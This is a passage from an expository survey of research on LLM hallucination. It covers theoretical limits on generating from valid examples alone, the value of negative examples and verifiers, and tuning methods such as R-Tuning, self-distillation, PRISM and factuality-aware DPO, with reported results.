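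Kleinberg and Mullainathan nevertheless proved that generation is possible for every countable list. Their learner gives up breadth to achieve this. Its early outputs range widely and include invalid strings, and it later narrows its range until it produces only valid ones. They left open whether another learner could have both validity and breadth.

### Why validity costs breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most lists no learner can achieve both validity and breadth. In their version, training strings come at random from a fixed distribution that gives every string in $K$ some probability and every other string none. Validity and breadth together require the set of strings a model can output to equal the set of unseen strings in $K$. If the list is not identifiable in the limit, no learning algorithm can make its probability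 of failure approach zero for every such distribution as it receives more data.

The theorem also requires that a program can work out from the model's description whether the model could output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this holds for any model that writes one token at a time with a finite amount of computation per token, including one that calls a code interpreter. Later papers removed this requirement for all lists that fail a variant of Angluin's test.

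The proof shows how a model that achieves both validity and breadth could be used to identify $K$. The method puts all possible strings in a fixed order. After $n$ training examples, it records which of the first $n$ strings the model could output or has already seen, then chooses the earliest language on the list that agrees with this record. Once the model has both validity and breadth, the record describes $K$ correctly. Each wrong language that comes before $K$ on the list differs from $K$ on some string, so a long enough record eliminates them all. The method would therefore identify $K$, which is impossible if the list fails Angluin's condition.

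Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a list of languages that fails Angluin's condition remains unidentifiable when the data are random rather than chosen by an adversary. Suppose a learner's probability of naming the wrong language eventually stayed below one half for every distribution. Splitting the data into batches and taking a majority vote across them would then reduce the error probability almost exponentially, and the resulting learner would almost surely make only finitely many mistakes. This contradicts another of their results, that for any learner on such a list, there is a distribution on which it makes infinitely many mistakes with probability at least one third.

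In the example with one excluded number, a valid model can lose very little breadth. Suppose a learner's range is every number except the smallest one it has not seen. If $K$ excludes $s$, the learner eventually sees every number below $s$ and from then on leaves out exactly $s$, so it makes no errors. If $K$ is the set of all numbers, the learner always leaves out one valid number, though never the same one for long, so it misses the strict definition of breadth by a single string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a model can't come even this close to breadth on a non-identifiable list if its range must eventually stop changing, but developers might well accept a range that keeps changing.

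The theorem also depends on which strings a model can output, not how often it outputs them. A standard language model gives every token some probability, however small, so by these definitions it has full breadth and no validity. If breadth instead meant covering most of the probability, a model that recites its corpus would have both properties, given enough data. It would still miss the rare strings, which also cause the errors in the calibration bound.

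### What prior knowledge can replace

Results about the limit do not establish what happens with a finite corpus. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) studies the finite case, again with a corpus that contains only true statements. It distinguishes a proper learner, which must choose its model from a fixed class, such as everything one neural network design can express, from an improper learner, which may output any distribution.

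The main impossibility result needs a class of only two models. The statements are points on the line from 0 to 1. One model samples uniformly from the left half and the other from the right half. In one possible world, every point in the left half is true, but only a large finite set of scattered points in the right half is true. The corpus is drawn in equal parts from the left half and the scattered points. The left-hand model never hallucinates, while the right-hand model practically always does, because a random point almost surely misses the scattered ones. In the other possible world, the roles of the two halves are swapped.

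A learner can't tell from a corpus of $n$ statements which world produced it. If the number of scattered points is well above $2n^2$, the chance that the corpus contains any of them twice is below one quarter, by the same calculation as in the birthday problem. Without a repeat, the two worlds produce corpora that look exactly alike. In at least one world, any proper learner therefore has a probability above one third of picking the model that always hallucinates. A larger corpus does not help, because the same argument applies to a world with more scattered points. However, the learner could rule out the wrong model by having just one of its outputs checked, since that output is almost certain to be invalid.

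The construction works only because neither model resembles the corpus. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. If a learner could get within $\varepsilon$ of the source of its data by this measure, its hallucination rate would be at most $\varepsilon$, because the source never produces a falsehood. The result therefore applies to models that cannot match their data.

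Improper learners can always recite the corpus, but Wu and colleagues also found a condition under which they can do more without any invalid examples. The learner has to know in advance that the set of true statements belongs to a class of sets with finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that the class can divide into true and false in every possible way. The learner keeps every set in the class that contains the whole corpus. It then looks for distributions that put less than $\varepsilon$ of their probability outside each remaining set, and among these it chooses the most informative one. For VC dimension $d$ and failure probability $\delta$, this takes on the order of

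$$\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. The method works because the true set is always among those that remain, and with enough data the source itself meets the requirement. It is not computationally efficient.

This is an exception to the view that invalid examples are necessary, but it helps little with arbitrary facts. If every person has one birthday and any combination of birthdays is possible, the VC dimension equals the number of people, so the number of examples the learner needs grows in proportion to the population. A learner can also count as "informative" without covering the full range of valid statements. One measure that Wu and colleagues consider is the probability of generating text outside the corpus, and a learner that already has a large set of safe statements can score well on it by drawing only from that set.

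Even when the class is known, a proper learner can still produce invalid outputs. Suppose the true facts are one of two possible sets of 100, the sets share one fact, and the corpus repeats only that fact. A learner that must spread its probability evenly over one of the sets will choose the wrong one at least half the time in at least one of the two possible worlds. When it does, 99% of its outputs will be false. An improper learner could avoid this by repeating only the shared fact.

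### What a judge of invalid outputs adds

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kalai, Kamath et al., 2018) was published well before these impossibility results. It studies a learner that receives random valid examples and can query an invalidity oracle, a perfect verifier, to find out whether any given string is invalid. One example of such an oracle is a program that typesets mathematical formulas and rejects any with mismatched brackets. The learner must almost never produce invalid strings, and it must predict the valid data nearly as well as the best fully valid model in a class $Q$.

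Verdicts may not help proper learners enough. Suppose every model in the class outputs 0 half of the time and some other number the rest of the time, the corpus contains only 0, and just one of the other numbers is valid. A proper learner has to find that number by trying them one by one, whereas an improper learner could avoid the search by always outputting 0. Hanneke and colleagues prove that proper learners face the same problem with uniform distributions over boxes in $d$ dimensions, where the number of queries must grow exponentially with $d$.

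Their algorithm for improper learners works in rounds. In each round, it fits the best model in $Q$ that gives no probability to any string known to be invalid, then draws strings from this model and checks each one with the oracle. If all are valid, it stops and returns the model. Otherwise it adds the invalid ones to its list and fits again. If it runs out of rounds, it picks one of its earlier models at random and filters the output. A string passes the filter only if some later model could also have produced it, and the algorithm replaces any other string with one known to be valid. This filter makes the learner improper because the filtered model need not belong to $Q$.

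The number of verdicts is of the order of

$$\frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2\,\varepsilon_2}\,\log|Q|,$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss on one string, $\varepsilon_1$ is the extra loss that the learner may incur, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the permitted rate of invalid outputs. This is polynomial, but it can still be enormous. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each is one of at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ models, so $\log|Q|$ is about 11 billion. With $\varepsilon_1$ at a tenth of $M$ and $\varepsilon_2$ at 1%, the formula gives about a hundred trillion verdicts, leaving out constant factors. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and a learner that starts with a good model may need far fewer. Checking a finished model is much cheaper. If 300 random outputs are all valid, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate of invalid outputs is below about 1%.

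Invalid examples also remove the conflict between validity and breadth in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting. Gold showed that a learner can identify any language on a countable list if it sees every possible string, labelled by whether it belongs to the language. Kalavasis and colleagues used this result to build a learner that achieves both validity and breadth on every countable list, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples.

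A developer might hope to avoid the need for labels by training a separate program to catch hallucinations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that sees valid strings one at a time and can ask whether a language model could output a given string. It must eventually decide correctly whether any of the model's possible outputs are invalid. They proved that this is possible exactly when the list of languages is identifiable in the limit, so a detector trained only on valid text faces the same obstacle as the model it checks. The previous section's reduction shows that writing valid text requires the ability to recognise it, and this result shows how hard recognition is to learn from valid text alone. (Their illustration is unfortunate. They say that no detector exists for the multiples of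 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the greatest common divisor identifies those languages.)

Karbasi and colleagues show that detection is always possible when the detector receives labelled invalid strings as well as valid ones. In their setting, every possible string is eventually labelled, so a very simple detector is enough. It classifies the model as sound until it finds a string that is labelled invalid and that the model could output. If such a string exists, the detector eventually finds it. The result depends heavily on this complete labelling, because the detector may have to wait for a label on the very string that the model gets wrong. With a limited number of labels, a detector has to generalise from the errors it has seen to others, and the theorem does not guarantee that it can.

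### Negative examples without a judge

Under some conditions, a learner can generate its own invalid examples. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) assumes that the number of possible strings is finite, that the learner knows a class of rules containing the one that separates valid strings from invalid ones, and that its examples are uniformly random valid strings. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that a guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small error.) The learner must produce a distribution close to uniform over all valid strings, so nearly all its outputs must be valid and they must cover nearly all valid strings.

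Suppose there are a million possible strings, of which 100 are valid. The learner starts with any rule in the class that accepts all the valid examples it has seen. With enough examples, such a rule almost certainly accepts nearly all valid strings, but it may also accept many invalid ones, perhaps 500,000 strings in total. The learner then draws 50 strings at random from those the rule accepts. The chance that any of them is valid is about 1%, so the learner can treat all 50 as invalid without anyone labeling them.

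The learner next finds a rule that accepts the valid examples and rejects these 50 strings, and keeps only the strings that both rules accept. A new rule that accepted more than half of the previous 500,000 strings would have a chance below $2^{-50}$ of rejecting all 50. Even if the class contains a billion rules, the learner is very unlikely to have found such a rule, so at most 250,000 strings should remain. Each further round removes at least half of the remaining strings and keeps nearly all the valid ones.

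The rounds cannot continue until only valid strings remain. When 50,000 strings are left, the chance that a batch of 50 contains a valid one has risen to about 10%, and the learner would soon be rejecting valid strings. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis therefore stop while the remaining set is still larger than the valid set by a limited factor. They then remove most of the remaining errors with a different learning method, which needs only averages over examples, not individual labels.

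The efficient version of this algorithm also needs fast procedures for fitting rules and for sampling from and counting the strings that several rules accept together. But it can do without a judge because it assumes that all valid strings are equally common, so a large set that supplies almost none of the corpus must be mostly invalid. In ordinary text, a statement may be absent because it is false or because few people had reason to state it, so treating unseen text as invalid would also penalise true statements that people rarely write down.

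### Accepting a few errors

Other researchers have looked for useful guarantees that need no invalid examples, and one way to get them is to require less breadth. Kleinberg and co-authors rank all strings by preference, for instance with simple ones first, and measure the density of the learner's outputs, which is the share of valid strings it produces going down the ranking. A learner can eventually stop making errors and still reach a density of one half. No learner can do better, because the adversary can always show the other half first.

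This guarantee allows a learner to produce a simple string very late. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each valid string a deadline that depends on its place in the order. The paper proves that on some lists, however late the deadlines are, any learner that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero if late strings don't count.

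One such list contains the set of all whole numbers and, for each $j$, a set made up of the powers of two and the numbers up to $j$. The adversary can show the numbers up to $j$ and then only powers of two for a very long time. Because all other numbers might be invalid, the learner also has to keep to powers of two, and it misses the deadlines of nearly all the other numbers. The adversary then shows a few more small numbers and repeats the process.

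Ganju and colleagues found that a learner allowed to keep making errors, at a rate that falls towards zero, can reach a density of one half on every countable list, with all strings on time, if the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to a string's place in the order. The number of errors it needs depends on the deadlines. Suppose the $i$-th valid string is due by step $i^2$, so that 1,000 strings have come due after a million steps. The number of errors by any step cannot be negligible compared with the number of strings due by then, so here it must be on the order of 1,000, or 0.1% of all outputs. The errors come from guesses that go beyond the evidence, and the learner never finds out which guesses were wrong. Such errors may be too risky for a chatbot that gives medical advice but acceptable for a program that proposes conjectures for someone else to check.

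### An experiment with wrong answers

These theorems suggest that tuning on correct answers should do little to make a model reject plausible wrong ones. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* They used the ordinary likelihood objective to tune one copy of a model on questions with correct answers and another copy on the same questions with wrong answers picked from the options. To answer a new question, their system subtracts the second copy's log-probability for each option from the first copy's and picks the option with the highest result.

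The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. Mistral-7B is an open base model, and the other two models were already instruction-tuned.

| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Before tuning | Tuned on correct answers | Combined with the copy tuned on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
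| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

Most of the gain came early. For Mistral-7B, increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The combined system did about as well when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the copy tuned on correct answers with the untuned model.

They also found that tuning on correct answers made those answers more probable and text from unrelated subjects less probable, but only slightly reduced the probability of the most plausible wrong answer to each question. The likelihood loss penalises invalid text only indirectly, and in this experiment it mostly penalised text that the model was unlikely to generate anyway.

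It is less clear why the wrong answers helped so much. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for new questions, so the model must already have had the knowledge, and the wrong answers brought it out. But some of the gain may depend little on the answers being false. When they used wrong answers from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano" for a question about chemical compounds, accuracy still reached 70%, above the 66% from correct answers alone. Subtracting a second model's probabilities may remove a bias towards common phrases. Wrong options in a test may also share a style that a model can learn to recognise. Plausible wrong answers worked best, which suggests their content matters too. The combined system cannot easily generate text, so the experiment does not show that the method reduces hallucinations in free-form answers.

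### From the theorems to preference pairs and rewards

The impossibility results apply to learning from valid examples alone, which includes pretraining on truthful text and instruction tuning on good answers. They do not apply to preference tuning or reinforcement learning with a verifier, which can both learn from wrong answers. All three groups that proved the results cite feedback after pretraining as the kind of information their learners lack.

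A preference label, however, records only which answer someone preferred. Both answers in a pair may be false, or both may be true and differ only in style. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied a cleaner signal, in which exactly one string in each pair is valid but the learner does not know which. If the set of valid strings $K$ is all numbers except 7, every pair contains 7, and two different pairs are enough to reveal it. If two candidate languages have no strings in common, an adversary choosing the pairs can always show one string from each, and the learner never finds out which language is valid. Preference labels would resolve the second case if people always preferred the valid answer.

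The number of verdicts needed depends heavily on the kind of error. A rule such as "close every bracket" may take only a few rejected outputs to learn, because each one is evidence about many other strings. Arbitrary facts can take many more. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday at random, without repeating a date, will hear "wrong" 182 times on average before finding the right one, while a single valid example would have given the answer. Verdicts are an inefficient way to teach such facts, but they can teach a model to stop guessing if it is allowed to abstain. Hamdan and Yuret's few hundred wrong answers and the hundred trillion verdicts in the worst-case formula are so far apart that neither figure is much use for planning a real training run.

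There is even less theory about how accurate the verdicts must be. The invalidity oracle is always correct, and so are the labels in the detection theorem, but Li and colleagues allow the adversary to corrupt some pairs. In the example with one excluded number, a learner can tolerate any finite number of corrupted pairs by counting, for each number, the pairs that do not contain it. If the number of corrupted pairs can grow without limit, even as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the total number of pairs, the adversary can make any two languages indistinguishable.

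A human judge who is wrong 1% of the time easily exceeds that limit, but the theorem assumes an adversary who places each mistake where it does the most harm. If mistakes are random and independent, developers can collect several verdicts on the same output and take the majority. More verdicts do not help when judges share a misconception, because they will keep approving the same false answer and training will make it more probable.

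## The view that better instruction and preference data can remove most hallucinations

A true answer can still be a bad training example for a model that lacks the information behind it. Many tuning researchers attribute a large share of hallucinations to such examples, and to preference labels that rank confident false answers above modest true ones. They would keep the instruction and preference tuning objectives, with small additions, and remove most hallucinations by choosing better data.

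### Answers the model does not know

Suppose a contractor writes a training answer that correctly gives a little-known person's birthday, a date the base model has never seen. The likelihood loss makes that date more probable, but it also teaches the model to answer questions about other people's birthdays with a date, even though the one it learned applies only to this person. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is usually credited with this diagnosis, which he gave in a 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*.

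Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short-answer factual questions, such as where a town is or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew before tuning, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, then sorted the questions into four categories.

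| Category | The base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer never right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

The researchers tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the Known answers and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, the model had learned every answer in the training set, and the copies with more Unknown examples did worse on new questions. A simple linear formula described the pattern well:

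$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples learned so far, as shares of the training set. The damage extended to kinds of question that the training set did not contain, with smaller coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0.

The copy tuned only on Unknown questions did worst. After 50 passes, it answered 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, down from a peak of 95.6%. Stopping early or filtering out the Unknown examples avoids most of this loss. But filtering too strictly can also lower accuracy. A copy tuned only on HighlyKnown questions reached 40.5% on the whole test set, against 43.6% for one tuned only on MaybeKnown questions, apparently because a model also needs training on facts it retrieves only some of the time.

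What a tuned model does when it has no answer depends on the same examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that it falls back on the best single guess for all the unfamiliar training questions together:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in U}\mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the desired answer to example $i$ (or the reward function, in reinforcement learning), and $P$ is a distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. Under the likelihood loss, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. To check this, the researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model split its probability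 about equally between B and C, whichever answer was correct.

A similar experiment tested abstention on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions abstained about equally often regardless of familiarity. The number of these labels therefore matters less than whether they are attached to questions the particular model cannot answer.

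### Forgetting and bluffing

Schulman's account concerns a habit of answering without knowledge. In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose that much of the measured damage is ordinary forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before tuning. They tuned three open models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

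| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Standard, with the Unknown facts left out | – | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of standard | about 91% |

Attention layers are the parts of the network that move information between positions in a text. Training them alone lets the model learn the format of the task but almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation allows the new facts in. The developer first tunes the model for one pass on known facts, freezes a copy as the "teacher", and then continues on all the data with the loss

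$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(p^{\tau}_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{\theta})\big].$$

The task loss is the usual likelihood loss, $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term (1 in these experiments), and $p^{\tau}$ is the next-token distribution sharpened with temperature $\tau=0.5$. The teacher comes first in the divergence, so the penalty is large where the model no longer gives probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Penalizing changes to the model's parameters instead of its outputs left accuracy between 78% and 84%.

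Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Standard tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's answers 52.3% of the time, the standard model's 50.5% and the attention-only model's 47.2%.

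To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" in Greece, and others had random codes for names. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names looked real and by at most 4 when they were codes. Names that mixed real fragments with code fell in between. The researchers explain this with a model of memory in which each subject $x$ has an internal vector $k_x$ and each answer $y$ an output vector $u_y$. To a first approximation, learning that subject $j$ has answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an older subject $h$ by

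$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products. Learning about Bergadena therefore pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar internal vectors. A random code has little overlap with Milan and does little harm.

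If tuning merely taught a habit of answering, the codes should have done as much damage as the names, so this result is good evidence that forgetting causes most of the loss of known facts. It is much weaker evidence about Schulman's original worry, because a model that keeps every fact it had can still invent a birthday for a stranger, and these experiments don't count that as hallucination. Kang and colleagues tested this case and found that the answer depends on how the training data treats unfamiliar questions. Self-distillation and layer freezing protect what a model knows, but a model also needs examples of abstention, or some other signal, to learn the limits of its knowledge.

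### Tuning a model to express doubt

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) turned the diagnosis into a training method. The developer asks the base model every question in the training set once, then puts the questions it answers correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. Each training example contains the question, the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set. The model is trained with the ordinary likelihood loss on the answer and the statement of certainty. In a simpler variant, "I don't know" replaces the answer to uncertain questions. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) still used R-Tuning as a standard method for teaching refusal, with refusals as the targets, as in this variant.

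R-Tuning did better than plain instruction tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons on three LLaMA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The comparisons used average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The gains varied widely. On familiar subjects in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning gained less than half a point. For the largest model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, it raised the score from 51.9% to 68.9%. Average precision measures only how well the model ranks its answers, so a developer must still choose the confidence below which it should abstain.

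Asking each question only once is also a crude test of knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning will then teach it to be sure of those answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that asks each question ten times and measures how much the answers vary. The half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure", without checking whether any answer is right. This variant generally did better than the original.

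Gekhman and colleagues tested such labels on a model tuned on equal numbers of Known and Unknown questions. With the original labels, the model answered every test question and was right on 43.0% of them. With the Unknown labels changed to "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the questions and was right on 61.8% of those. As shares of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. The new labels also removed most of the harm from long training. After 50 passes through the training data, the model still answered 55.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was still 61.8%.

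Long answers, such as biographies, are harder to relabel because they may mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) avoids much of this problem by using the model's own answers as training examples for factual instructions. Lin and colleagues also tuned one model on text from a pretrained model and another on text from a version that could consult retrieved documents. Retrieval should make the training text more accurate, but the second model was less factual, probably because the retrieved documents contained facts new to it. Gekhman and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their findings.

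*PRISM* keeps the original answers but lowers the model's confidence in doubtful parts of them. For this method, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) break each training answer into small factual claims and give each sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1. A sentence that depends on an earlier one inherits the higher of the two risks. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t \alpha_t\big(-\log(1-p_t)\big),$$

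where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the training token at position $t$, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens in factual claims, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The factor $\alpha_t$ equals the sentence's risk if the token belongs to a factual claim and passes two tests, and is zero otherwise. The token must be the model's top choice, and it must remain so if its probability is multiplied by one minus the risk and the other tokens share what it loses.

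For a single token, a loss of $-\log p - c\log(1-p)$ is lowest at $p=1/(1+c)$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a risk of 0.5, and ignoring the different averaging of the two terms, the penalty is mild, lowering the target probability from 100% to about 95%. The second test also has the odd effect of exempting the claims that the annotations mark as least supported, because by this formula the penalty can never apply at a risk of 1. For example, if a token has probability 0.8 and its nearest rival 0.1, a risk of 0.5 would change these to 0.4 and 0.3, so the penalty applies. A risk of 0.6 would change them to 0.32 and 0.34, so it does not.

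The gains are modest too. Compared with plain instruction tuning, *PRISM* raised the average of three factual tests from 74.0 to 74.5 on Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 on Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 on Llama 3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B, a penalty ten times weaker gave 73.7, below plain tuning, so the half-point gain may be noise. The tests also measure faithfulness to sources more than recall of facts, because the two question-answering tests gave the models retrieved passages and the other scored whether an output was supported by a given text.

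### What preference tuning can reweight

The limits of preference tuning follow from the solution that the first section stated without proof. For one prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

with reward $r$, reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and penalty weight $\beta$. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

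Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into $J$, the reference terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives a particular false answer with probability 0.30 and "I don't know" with probability 0.01. If the reward for abstaining exceeds the reward for the false answer by $\Delta$, then after ideal tuning

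$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{abstain})}{\pi^*(\text{false})}=\frac{0.01}{0.30}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Making abstention 99 times as likely as the false answer requires $e^{\Delta/\beta} = 2{,}970$, so $\Delta$ must be about $8\beta$. If all the model's other answers are also false and earn the same low reward, making abstention 99 times as likely as all the false answers combined requires a $\Delta$ of about $9.2\beta$.

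That requirement is modest. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of $8\beta$ is 0.8, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that 69% of raters prefer the abstention. Tuning can turn a moderate preference for either response into near certainty. If two thirds of raters prefer the confident false answer, the reward gap is $\ln 2$ in its favour, and tuning multiplies the ratio of false answers to abstentions by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The model would then give the false answer about 30,000 times as often as it abstained.

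The reward must also depend on whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose a reward model scores every abstention 0.8 above every answer. On a question that the reference model answers correctly 90% of the time and abstains from 1% of the time, tuning would make abstention about 33 times as likely as the right answer. Better preference data must therefore distinguish true answers from false ones on each question. A reward model can hallucinate about which answers are true, just as a language model can.

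Kang and colleagues showed that a reward model's errors on unfamiliar claims can increase hallucination in the model it is used to train. They built two reward models on Llama 2 7B, using labels from an automatic checker that consults retrieved text. The first was trained on biographies written by GPT-3.5, which contained many true facts unfamiliar to the reward model. It learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, and so overrated false ones. The second was trained on samples from Llama 2 7B itself, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it learned to score them low. The share of true facts in generated biographies was 47% after instruction tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For summaries of film and book plots, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%.

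### Preference pairs ranked by factuality

A more direct way to teach a model to separate true from false is to choose the preferred answer in each pair by its factuality. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2024), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues score a model's answers for factuality, then use the more factual answer in each pair as the preferred one for DPO, a method that learns directly from preference pairs. Raters' taste for confident prose therefore doesn't influence the labels.

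Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, start instead from existing preference data and repair it. Their method, F-DPO, labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It then adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta(\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\lambda\,\Delta h)}\Big)\Big].$$

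As before, $\rho(y)$ is the amount by which tuning has raised the log-probability of an answer. $\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is not, and 0 if both have the same label. In ordinary DPO, training on a pair weakens once the model has begun to favour the preferred answer. With the recommended $\lambda=100$, it continues at almost full strength until the log-odds have moved by close to 100. In a 200-token answer, that is a shift of only half a unit per token.

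The researchers built 45,000 pairs from a public preference collection and from true answers that a language model had rewritten to include errors. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the factuality labels and scored the tuned models' answers from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
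| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, and both of its parts, swapping and the margin, contributed. On Qwen2-7B, swapping alone lowered the hallucination rate from 23.8% to 17.6%, and the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%. But F-DPO made Gemma-2-2B worse, contrary to the claim that it improves on every untuned model.

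The largest gains should also be discounted somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. A tuned model can score well by matching GPT-4o-mini's judgments, including its mistaken ones. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human scores on a sample, which is reassuring but leaves room for shared errors. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 instructions, the gains almost disappeared. F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate for four models and raised it for three, compared with their untuned versions, and no rate changed by more than about two percentage points. Most of the untuned rates were already below 5%, so there was little room for improvement. The best outside evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at picking the one true option from 50.0% to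 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

### Answers the reference model almost never gives

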